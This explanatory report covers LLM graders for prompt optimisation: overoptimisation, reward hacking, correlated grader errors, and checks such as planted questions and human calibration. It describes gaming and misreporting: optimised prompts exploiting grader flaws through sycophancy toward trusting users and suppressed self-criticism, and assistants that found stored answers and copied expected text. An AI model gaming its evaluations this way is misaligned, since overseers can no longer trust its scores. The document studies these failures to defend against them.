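*Ranking* two prompts requires the grader's error to be the same for both. To check this, the group subtracts the raters' score difference between the two reviews of each draft from the grader's. Suppose the results average close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40 drafts, the standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.04$, so the grader's scores could still be biased toward one prompt by as much as 0.08. The group can then act on a lead of 0.15 between two prompts of this kind, but should have people check a lead of 0.03. If the average is far from zero, something that changed between the prompts affects the grader's scores differently from the raters'. It also helps to test two versions that differ only in length or tone, because a large difference in their scores is a warning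 even without human ratings.

For *final decisions*, such as sending reviews to authors without anyone reading them first or publishing a figure for their quality, the grader's scores have to be accurate in absolute terms. The grader would need to agree with the raters about as well as they agree with each other on reviews from the final prompt. The group would also need to set a pass threshold using its own ratings and confirm it on new ones. None of the borrowed graders described here has passed such a test on open-ended writing for a new task. The test would take nearly as many ratings as judging the final prompt directly, so people should make the final decision.

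Based on the published evidence, an LMCA-style grader that uses a strong current model is worth trying for screening prompts that review philosophical drafts. If the group lacks rated examples for each draft, it should use the grader to rank prompts only after the grader has passed the test above.

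## What happens when prompts are optimised against a grader

A grader can be accurate on the answers a team checked and still mislead an optimiser. The optimiser tries many prompts and keeps the ones that score highest, which may include prompts that make the assistant write answers the grader overrates. If the search continues long enough, the score may keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, or *reward hacking* when the higher score comes from exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

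### How a search finds the grader's mistakes

Suppose an optimiser proposes two changes to the statute assistant's prompt. One makes the assistant check which decree applies, which corrects 4% of its answers. The other makes every answer open with a list of legal provisions, which corrects nothing but leads the grader to pass another 8% of the answers. If the optimiser can keep only one change, it keeps the list because it compares only the average grades, even though nobody planned to fool the grader. The next round starts from the prompt that adds the list, so every later version is likely to add it too.

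Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets this out formally. Let $R(x, y)$ be the true quality of output $y$ on input $x$, and $\hat R(x, y)$ the grader's score. Their averages over the assistant's outputs under prompt $p$ are $J(p)$ and $\hat J(p)$, which earlier sections called $S_h$ and $S_g$. A search for a high $\hat J$ can succeed by raising true quality or by raising the grader's overestimate, $\hat J(p) - J(p)$, which is the $E(p)$ of the earlier comparison between prompts. The clearest sign of overoptimisation is a step from one prompt to the next in which

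$$\hat J(p_{t+1}) > \hat J(p_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(p_{t+1}) < J(p_t).$$

Wahi illustrates the process with an invented system that gives only five different answers. In words, they might be these:

| Answer | How often | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Good | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Overrated | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Badly overrated | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

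This grader would pass most checks. On ordinary answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality, and its average is almost exactly right. Now let the system write several answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. The averages follow by arithmetic:

| Answers to choose from | Grader's average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
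| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to eight answers to choose from, selection mostly replaces useless answers with good ones. With more than eight, it increasingly picks answers that the grader overrates. Only one answer in 200 is badly overrated, which is too rare to matter without selection for high scores. But when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from 100, 39% of the winners are badly overrated, and average quality is lower than with no selection at all.

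A constant error would do no harm here, just as it would do none in a comparison of two prompts. If a grader scored every answer 0.2 too high, the same answers would still score highest. Leniency becomes a problem only when the grader is more lenient towards some outputs than others and the search can produce more of the outputs it grades leniently.

The decline can also start immediately. In a second version of the example, the grader gives a score of 0.90 to the useless answer that the system produces half the time. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers then cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

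### Early experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising against an imitation grader affects true quality in a laboratory setting. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the study treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

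For best-of-$n$, the true gain fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant $\alpha$ reflects how useful the imitation is at first, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors take over. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Going from 1,000 attempts to 60,000 only moves $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2, so selection has to search very hard to get far. Training the model's weights followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger imitations, and imitations trained on more ratings, generally allowed higher true scores.

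The paper also explains why random error alone can't produce the fall. If the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, part of any lead is real, in the same proportion as in the earlier discussion of the winner's curse. A higher score then still means higher quality on average, though the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in scores. Since Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, their imitations must have made another kind of error, which grew among the highest-scoring answers.

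These experiments used small models from the GPT-3 era and no human raters during the optimisation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a model edited 23 college application essays written by students, while another copy scored them and suggested improvements, for five rounds. Three human raters also scored every version, using the same rubric as the model.

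With GPT-3.5, the grader's scores rose well above human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept improving. With GPT-4, the grader's scores were still too high, but human scores were rising again by the end.

A second grader, the same model without the earlier conversation, stayed close to the human raters. The gap between the original grader's scores and the human ratings was also small enough to be due to chance when the editor and the grader were given different amounts of the earlier exchange. Pan and colleagues suspect that the editor and the grader, two copies of the same model, share blind spots, but this can't be the whole explanation because the second grader presumably had them too. The conversation itself seems to have pushed the grader towards agreement. A prompt optimiser usually has the grader score each output afresh,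 which should avoid this particular problem.

### Failures in a working system

The most detailed account of what can go wrong with prompts is Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes several months of running prompt optimisers on commercial work. Nine of the ten test sets concerned contracts and legal compliance, and the tenth concerned code quality. Most had fewer than 20 cases, every score came from a single run, and all the models belonged to one family. The report is therefore good evidence that certain failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

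In one compliance task, an assistant had to find faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong. A grader compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant's precision in finding defects did not change.

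The size of that jump is less certain than its cause. The set had fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 gives both percentages (3 out of 13 gives the first, and 12 out of 15 would give the second), so the grader may have scored different cases before and after. The starting figure may also have been too low. Elsewhere the report describes the same kind of grader failing a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may have gone to explanations that already deserved to pass. Nobody rated the explanations independently, but the optimiser clearly raised the score a great deal without making the assistant any better at its main job.

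Another failure came from the program that read the scores. In an early prototype, an optimiser was improving the prompt of a grader that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the grader returned prose with no scores, and the program recorded each missing score as a 3. The original grader had given scattered 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 happened to be slightly closer to the human ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser selected the placeholder prompt as the best. A person noticed the problem only when checking the result by hand.

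In the third case, a program that imported human decisions marked contracts as compliant unless it found a certain piece of text, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled one contract compliant even though the contract lacked tax clauses required by law. The assistant lost points for correctly reporting the missing clauses. The optimiser treated this as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

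A better grader would not have prevented the problem with the tax rules, because the grader was applying a bad label it had been given. In other early runs, the assistants could access stored answers, which raised their scores far above what they achieved without them. The optimiser receives only a score, so it responds the same way to a grader's bias, a programming error, a bad label or leaked answers.

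The report also shows the kind of error that an optimiser could exploit next. The code grader scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, but the service would eventually run out of memory and crash, and an expert scored it 1. The grader praised another program's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. If an optimiser used this grader to improve a coding assistant's prompt, instructions to write tidy code would probably raise the score more than instructions to test it.

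### Six attempts to improve a grader

A natural response is to improve the grader until it no longer makes such mistakes. Wahi tried this with the code grader in six rounds. The report gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of repositories:

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
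| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second type of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric doesn't help and that a fixed order of output does. The report describes the last change as a gain of 9.3 percentage points, but this is measured from round 5, the worst round. The grader matched the reference score on only three more repositories than it did with the original rubric. Even if it gained three and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in four. If it gained five and lost none since round 5, the probability would be about one in sixteen. The lower average error is somewhat better evidence, and some benefit is reasonable to expect because reasoning can only influence a score that comes after it.

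The reference scores are a bigger problem because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A language model rated the other 39, after being tuned until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Most of the table therefore measures whether one model's scores match another's.

The grader reached 80% agreement on the small set used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54 repositories. Wahi's report gives the size of the tuning set as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If it was the 15 repositories that the engineers rated, 80% means 12 matches. If those 12 still matched in the full test, the grader agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the model that labelled the remaining repositories may instead have rated differently from the engineers. The data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

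Other attempts to tune graders had more success, though neither result is conclusive. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) added 20 human-rated examples to a grader's prompt. Agreement on 10 other samples, measured by the average distance between the scores, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. *SPLICE* (2026) searched automatically for a better rubric and reached an average rank correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings across six grader models. However, a rubric search can overfit to its human ratings, just as a prompt search can overfit to its grader. The optimised rubric in *SPLICE* includes "default high" wording, which may work only because most ratings in the dataset are high.

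### Prompts that describe the exploit

When an optimiser does exploit a grader, it has to write the trick into a prompt that people can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether the trick is visible there and what happens if somebody removes it. They ran GEPA, the optimiser introduced at the start, in three settings with deliberately flawed scoring:

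- *Quiz questions with hints.* Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the assistant scores only if it gives that answer. On the other half, it has to be right.
- *Delusional beliefs.* Users ask whether a far-fetched idea is true. Notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical. With trusting users the score rewards agreement, and with sceptical ones it rewards a sensible reply.
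- *Word chains.* The assistant links two words through common phrases and then lists every reason why its links might be invalid. An LLM grader reads the whole response, so honest criticism can cost points.

The word chains are closest to ordinary prompt improvement, because the flaw is a real weakness of an LLM grader and not a rule that the researchers wrote into the score. The assistant was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, and the models that rewrote its prompt were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These are the highest-scoring prompts for one type of quiz hint and for the other two settings:

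| Setting | What the prompt said to do | Score | True quality | Exploit used, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, with an earlier wrong answer in the conversation | Repeat the earlier answer | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Delusional beliefs | Agree with trusting users, correct sceptical ones | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | Declare every link valid | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The strategies were explicit in the prompts. The quiz prompt stated that a repeated answer earns full marks even if it is wrong. The prompt for delusional beliefs divided users into believers and sceptics, and recommended offering believers quantum physics as supporting evidence. The word-chain prompt included the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

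Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the passages that described the exploit. Scores fell and true quality rose in all three settings. For word chains, average true quality rose from 0.39 to 0.49, and the share of responses without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%.

Some of that improvement follows from how true quality is defined. For word chains, it is the average of two marks, one for the chain itself and one for honest self-criticism. The published figures imply that the mark for the chain was about 0.25 before the deletion and 0.23 after it. Deleting the passages therefore made the assistant more honest about its chains without improving them. The chains became little or no worse, which is encouraging for a team that wants to keep the useful parts of an optimised prompt.

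The model that did the deleting was given a description of the exploit. When it was given only a general definition of reward hacking instead, it did about as well on the quiz and the delusional beliefs, but on word chains the share of responses without self-criticism fell only from 47% to 43%. It didn't treat an instruction to leave out the critique as an exploit, because it hadn't been told that the user had asked for one. Anyone who reviews an optimised prompt therefore needs to know the task well.

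Deletion can also leave traces of the removed content in a prompt. In one case the remaining text called the assistant "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which was enough to make it copy the script's answer more often. A fault that the assistant already has also need not appear in the prompt. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the assistant rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt said, so there was no need for the optimised prompts to discourage self-criticism.

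Three of the four versions of the optimiser included an instruction to look for exploits, because the models that wrote the prompts otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without that instruction, GEPA still found the quiz exploits easily, but in each of the other two settings only one of nine runs produced prompts that used the exploit more than 60% of the time. The prompts from the one such word-chain run were also much less explicit about the exploit. A model that checked them for it recognised it in 32% of cases, compared with 93% for prompts written with the instruction. This is very little data, but that run most resembles what an ordinary team would do, and it suggests that reading the prompt is a less reliable check than the main results imply.

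### Real gains from optimised prompts

Optimisation often improves the assistant on measures that the grader can't influence. Hu and Tang found such gains on question classification. Ryan and colleagues also found them with an airline assistant, even though they optimised against an LLM-based grader.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared optimised prompts with a one-line original on three tests with answer keys: science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. Prompts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote after seeing its own mistakes consistently did better on new questions than the original. Even after 100 steps on the same 30 training questions, they showed no sign of overfitting.

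Melcer and colleagues then replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. In most versions of the experiment, this did no detectable harm. They explain that the optimiser rarely learned anything from a particular question and mostly added general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to fit the length limit. The evidence is stronger for the simple optimiser, which they ran 30 times per condition. They ran the optimiser that tested each new prompt on separate questions only five times per condition, which gave them about a one in eight chance of detecting even a large drop.

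The separate questions used to test proposed prompts may matter more than the training questions. Bad feedback from the training questions leads to some bad proposals, which a good test can reject. If the test questions also have wrong answers, the optimiser may keep those proposals. In one of the comparisons, arithmetic results got worse when both sets had wrong answers.

One of the best optimised prompts gained accuracy from a false rule. The logic puzzles ask whether each character tells the truth or lies, and the answer is "unknown" if this can't be determined. An LLM critic wrongly judged that one puzzle had a definite answer, and the optimiser then wrote a rule that these puzzles always do. The assistant had been giving up too early and answering "unknown" far too often, so the false rule still raised its accuracy on the test. The same prompt would do badly on a set of puzzles where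 "unknown" was usually correct.

These results seem to contradict the field report, in which one kind of wrong label led to the loss of the tax rules. The pattern of the errors probably explains the difference. Melcer and colleagues' wrong answers were mostly random, so no instruction could have produced them reliably. The wrong compliance label penalised one specific behaviour, and deleting a rule was enough to avoid the penalty.

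Checks with other graders are also somewhat reassuring. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compared ten prompts from its new optimiser with ten from a rival, after both optimisers had used Llama 3.3 as their grader. Under Llama 3.3, the new optimiser's prompts averaged 4.68 and the rival's 4.50. The new optimiser also stayed ahead when graders from other model families scored the same outputs against reference answers. Its lead was therefore not just a quirk of Llama 3.3, though the other graders could share some of Llama's biases.

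The field report's strongest evidence of a real gain comes from a set of 100 contracts. The optimised prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 contracts used for training and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two contracts, and a repeat run without any changes typically moved a result by up to one. An LLM grader also scored both groups, so some of the gain could come from matching the grader's preferences.

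### Prompt search compared with training

Prompt search may be less prone to reward hacking than training because it makes far fewer attempts and a prompt has room for only a limited number of tricks. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no prompt matched the score of a model trained on the same flawed reward. The trained models needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many responses to reach those scores, so part of their lead probably came from more searching. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, also found that training was better at discovering loopholes. But Wahi points out that the widely cited 25-fold gap in that study comes from a single example about social media.

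Wahi's comparison concludes that neither method is always safer. One reason is that the size of a change to a prompt says little about the size of its effect. For training and selection, researchers can measure or limit how far the outputs move from the original ones. If that movement is $d$ (the KL divergence this time, without the square root), and the grader's errors on any two outputs differ by at most $M$, then the average overestimate can grow by no more than

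$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

For the better of two answers, $d$ is at most 0.19. In the earlier example where the grader overrates the useless answer, the formula limits the growth of the overestimate to 0.30, and the actual growth is 0.23. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt gives no such guarantee, because one new sentence can change every answer.

Prompting's limited reach also helps only if it can't reach the grader's worst errors. Wahi's five-answer example includes a restricted method that stands in for prompting, since it can shift the mix of answers in only one direction and by a limited amount. It ended with a true quality of 0.60 against the grader that overrates rare answers, because it couldn't concentrate on the worst of them, but 0.04 against the grader that overrates the common useless answer. Real prompts don't work like this formula, but the example shows why a weak optimiser doesn't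 protect against a grading mistake that the assistant's ordinary answers already trigger.

### Which conditions decide the outcome

The pattern of the grader's errors probably matters most. Random errors mainly waste effort and inflate the reported score. A consistent error is dangerous if one instruction can trigger it on many inputs, as with the standard terms in the contract explanations. Teams can look for such errors by asking what a lazy writer could add to every answer to raise its grade.

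How much real improvement is still available also matters. A careless first prompt has plenty of faults, and fixing them is often the easiest way to raise the score. Once they are fixed, a trick may be the only easy way left to raise it. In the five-answer example, optimising against the same grader more than doubled quality at first, then drove it below its starting point. A team that stops after a few productive rounds runs less risk than one that lets an optimiser use up its whole budget.

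Feedback can speed up both real improvements and changes that only raise the grader's score. If GEPA passes on a comment that an answer "lacks the standard terminology", the fastest way to satisfy the grader is to have the prompt ask for that terminology, whether or not it makes the answer better. But removing the feedback would also slow down real improvement, because it includes useful criticism.

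What the grader reads also matters. In the word-chain task, the assistant could influence its own mark by commenting on its work, and Biddulph and Carroll removed this commentary when they measured the true quality of the chains. A reliable reference answer also makes it harder to raise the mark through style alone. A long optimisation run is therefore probably safer for the statute assistant, whose answers can be compared with the agency's official ones, than for an assistant that writes condolence letters, which are judged mostly on tone and phrasing.

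## Independent checks on a grader used at scale

A flawed grader can lead a team to reject a good prompt, and if twenty teams at a company share that grader, the flaw affects all their results. Suppose the grader overrates answers that open with a list of legal provisions. Twenty teams try an instruction to open that way, all twenty record a gain, and the instruction becomes company policy. The grader would have reported those gains whether or not the answers improved, so the teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

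A formula from survey statistics shows how little such agreement is worth. If the errors in $k$ results have an average correlation of $\varphi$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent results. With $\varphi = 0.4$, twenty results are worth about 2.3, and no number of results is worth more than $1/\varphi = 2.5$. Running more comparisons doesn't help much, so the teams need checks whose errors come from somewhere else.

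### New inputs with the same grader

Held-out questions can reveal overfitting to the questions used for iteration, but not a bias in the grader that scores the answers. A prompt that copies vocabulary the grader scores highly would probably pass this check.

A held-out set also gradually loses its value as an independent check if a team acts on its score after every round, because the team is then selecting on that set too. Wahi froze the split at the start, never showed held-out cases to the optimiser, and recorded only their pass rate. The system raised a warning when the training pass rate rose and the held-out rate did not. But most of the held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, and the sets could reveal only gross failures.

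### A second grader

A second grader adds less the more often both graders are wrong about the same answer. The fire-safety grader disagreed with the human raters on 11.7% of the answers. Suppose a second grader has the same error rate. If the errors are independent, both graders are wrong on $0.117^2 = 1.4\%$ of the answers, and when they agree they are wrong 2% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on 5.4% of the answers, and when they agree they are wrong 6% of the time.

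The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human raters. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

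Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a developer and 0.39 between developers, and a panel with one model from each developer was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. But the nine models were also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, which has fixed labels.

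*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger difference between developers. It also found that accurate models make more similar errors than weak ones, so the two best graders available may be a poor pair. Pairing an LLM grader with a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM graders with the typed decision models described earlier, which return probabilities without writing text. The LLM graders repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one type to the other gained little.

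*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) also found that replacing the grader did not fix an improvement loop. A model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times, and a fixed formula measured how closely each version matched the correct table. On financial tables, the version the grader scored highest was on average worse than the first attempt, although better versions existed. Replacement graders from OpenAI and Anthropic did not detectably beat picking a version at random, but Kim tried them on only 75 to 143 tables.

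The statute team can measure the overlap by counting how many of the first grader's errors on its 100 human-rated answers the second grader repeats. With only about 12 errors, the estimate is rough. A second grader is most useful when it contradicts the first. If a new prompt leads by six points under one grader and ties under the other, the team has good reason to have people read the answers. The team learns much less when both graders show a gain.

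### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether agreement among graders is a sign that they agree with people. Five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each answer too. These are the average correlations between two raters:

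| Rubric | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On task quality, where a rater can check the requirements, graders agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two rubrics, which the study classes as subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. "Subjective" is an odd label for hallucinations, since a rater can often look up whether an answer invents facts. A team that measured only agreement among graders would have missed the weaker agreement with people, because on both subjective rubrics the graders agreed with each other about as well as people did.

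If graders and people were noisy measures of the same quality, a grader and a person would correlate at about $\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357} \approx 0.36$ on linguistic acceptability. The actual correlation is 0.207, so the graders must share a standard that people don't. Averaging many graders removes their individual noise but keeps this shared standard. By the usual formulas for averages, the mean score of an unlimited number of such graders would correlate with the mean score of many people about as well as 0.9 human raters would on linguistic acceptability, 1.4 on hallucinations and 2.5 on task quality.

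Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that no panel of these graders, however large, would match one person on the two subjective rubrics. They extrapolated from panels of one to five, assuming that each added grader contributes a fixed fraction of the previous one's gain. Gains from averaging shrink more slowly than that, and by the standard formula about eight such graders would match one person on hallucinations. Still, even an unlimited panel could replace only one or two people, so it is a poor substitute for human ratings on these rubrics. The gap varied a lot by language and nearly disappeared in Telugu.

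### Fourteen lenient graders

A majority vote fails when most graders share a bias. In Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then marked all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models. The error is the gap between the estimated share of valid feedback and the experts' share, in percentage points:

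| Method | Maximum error |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing marks | 4.8 |
| Veto: invalid if any 4 of the 14 object | 2.8 |
| Regression without human-rated sets | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-rated sets | 1.2 |

Most graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote misses any fault that most graders miss. The veto lets a few graders who noticed a fault overrule the rest, which raised specificity, the share of invalid feedback rejected, from 19% to 31%. It can't do much better because the graders missed many of the same faults, and no voting rule can find a fault that no grader reports. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders, compared with the $0.75^{14} \approx 2\%$ expected if each had independently caught a quarter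 of it.

The regression estimates how lenient each grader is. It applies the earlier pass-rate formula to every pairing of a model and a grader, then searches for the sensitivities, specificities and true shares of valid feedback that best fit all 196 observed pass rates. Pass rates alone don't show whether a lenient grader is marking bad feedback or a strict grader is marking good feedback, but human-rated sets do.

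The table makes the differences look larger than they are. Most of the majority vote's 14.8-point error came from missing or unreadable marks, which counted against the feedback. Jain and colleagues used the same human labels to choose the veto threshold of four and to test it. With five rated sets used for the regression, only one of the six was left to test it on, so the 1.2 is an average of errors on single sets, while the 2.8 is the largest error across all six. Without a grader, guessing that each model's feedback is as good as the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points.

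The regression still halves that error, and with only one rated set it did as well as the veto. But each set took the experts about 40 hours. The method also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model's feedback. This same assumption makes statistical corrections unreliable when a prompt changes.

### Fixed rules and planted cases

Ordinary code can run some checks that persuasive wording can't influence. For the statute assistant, a program can flag a prompt version that makes answers a fifth longer, confirm that every cited provision exists, and look for an opening phrase that many answers share. It can also stop the run when the grader's reply contains no readable score. These checks would catch a fixed preamble or a broken rubric, but they would miss a fluent misreading of a real decree.

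Wahi's system logged 13 rejections in about 50 iterations, but this total overstates how effective the fixed rules were. Six were reversals after a new run showed a lower pass rate, which in one case fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples while the checking program allowed one. Another was the placeholder rubric, which, according to the report, the system accepted and a person caught later. Three rejections stopped prompts that told the assistant to read files or run commands, the kind of trick the rules were meant to stop.

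The last of the 13 came from a planted case, a question that no honest answer can pass. The first such question was an accident. Its reference answer required the assistant to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Assistants that passed it had found the stored answers, and one wrote in its reasoning that it would copy the expected text. They scored 47 out of 47 on that set, but 68.1% after Wahi removed their access to files. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses the same idea to measure cheating on programming tasks, and found that stronger models generally cheat more.

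The statute team could plant a question about a decree that doesn't exist, with an invented floor area as its official answer. An assistant that gives that figure must have seen the official answer. If the grader passes an answer with a different figure, it isn't comparing answers with the reference. The team has to keep planted questions out of the average score and the optimiser's feedback, or the optimiser may write a rule to pass them. Passing this test doesn't rule out a leak that affects only some questions, and the test doesn't show whether the grader favours certain styles.

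### Human-rated answers that never change

A provider can update the model behind a grader without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) checks for this by having the grader re-score a fixed set of human-rated items at regular intervals. The items and their ratings never change, so a lasting change in the scores must come from the grader. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends never editing such a set, even to correct a label, and deciding in advance how much change in the scores is acceptable. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests an alert when results on fixed cases change by more than 5%.

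This check can't show how the grader treats a new prompt's answers, because the fixed set contains only old ones. To measure how much that matters, Li (2026, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*) had three graders each compare 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, and checked their scores against software tests. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the grader's error rates detectably differed between the two versions. In eight, the grader's scores showed a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm.

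The graders also accepted more failed patches from capable agents than from weak ones, even on the same tasks. Li found the same pattern in a follow-up with eight versions of another agent. Capable agents' mistakes probably look more convincing. If that holds for written answers, a grader will become more lenient as the statute assistant improves, while the grader's marks on the fixed set stay the same.

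### Passing uncertain cases to people

A team can also let the grader decide only the cases it is confident about. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this with a guarantee for pairwise comparisons. The user picks a tolerated disagreement rate $\alpha$ and a risk $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$P\big(\text{grader agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

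It works as follows:

1. People judge a calibration set, 500 pairs in the main experiments.
2. The grader judges each pair several times, each time with a different set of example preferences in its prompt. Its average probability for the winning answer is its confidence.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, a program counts the disagreements among the pairs above it and computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
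4. The program lowers the threshold until that limit would exceed $\alpha$, and keeps the last threshold that was still safe.
5. New pairs below the threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, for instance, people may disagree with the grader on at most 5 of 100 pairs above the threshold. The limit is 5 rather than 10 because the sample may, by chance, show less disagreement than there is overall.

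On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every pair. A chain of three models that could decline to judge a pair was given a target of 85% agreement. It judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. On summaries, with a target of 90%, the chain judged 56% of the pairs. Trusting GPT-4's stated probabilities almost never met the target on the Arena votes. People also agreed with each other less on the pairs that the chain declined to judge (82%, compared with 90% on the rest), which means that many of those pairs were hard for people too. Two later methods, *SCOPE* (2026) and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), also limit the error rate among accepted verdicts.

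The guarantee applies to single verdicts, so it doesn't establish which prompt is better. If the grader decides 63% of the pairs and is wrong on 15% of those, its errors could move the new prompt's win rate by up to 9 points if they all favoured the same prompt. The errors an optimiser exploits are often confident ones, so no person reviews them.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on some chatbots and judging others, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. But nobody had optimised those chatbots against the grader, so the statute team would need to calibrate again after a long optimisation run.

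### Blind human ratings

People who rate current outputs blind can detect a shared preference for answers that look right, which all the other checks miss. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this. During its tests, graders checked hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week, and people rated about 300 of them. If agreement between the graders and people falls too far, the system adjusts the graders' rubrics, and a person reviews the change before it takes effect.

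Raters should see a random sample, including cases on which every grader agrees. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a grader and a person label each sampled conversation independently, and another reviewer settles their disagreements. This saves expert time, but the reviewer never sees cases where the grader and the first person make the same error. The reviewer also reads the grader's reasoning before deciding, which could sway the decision.

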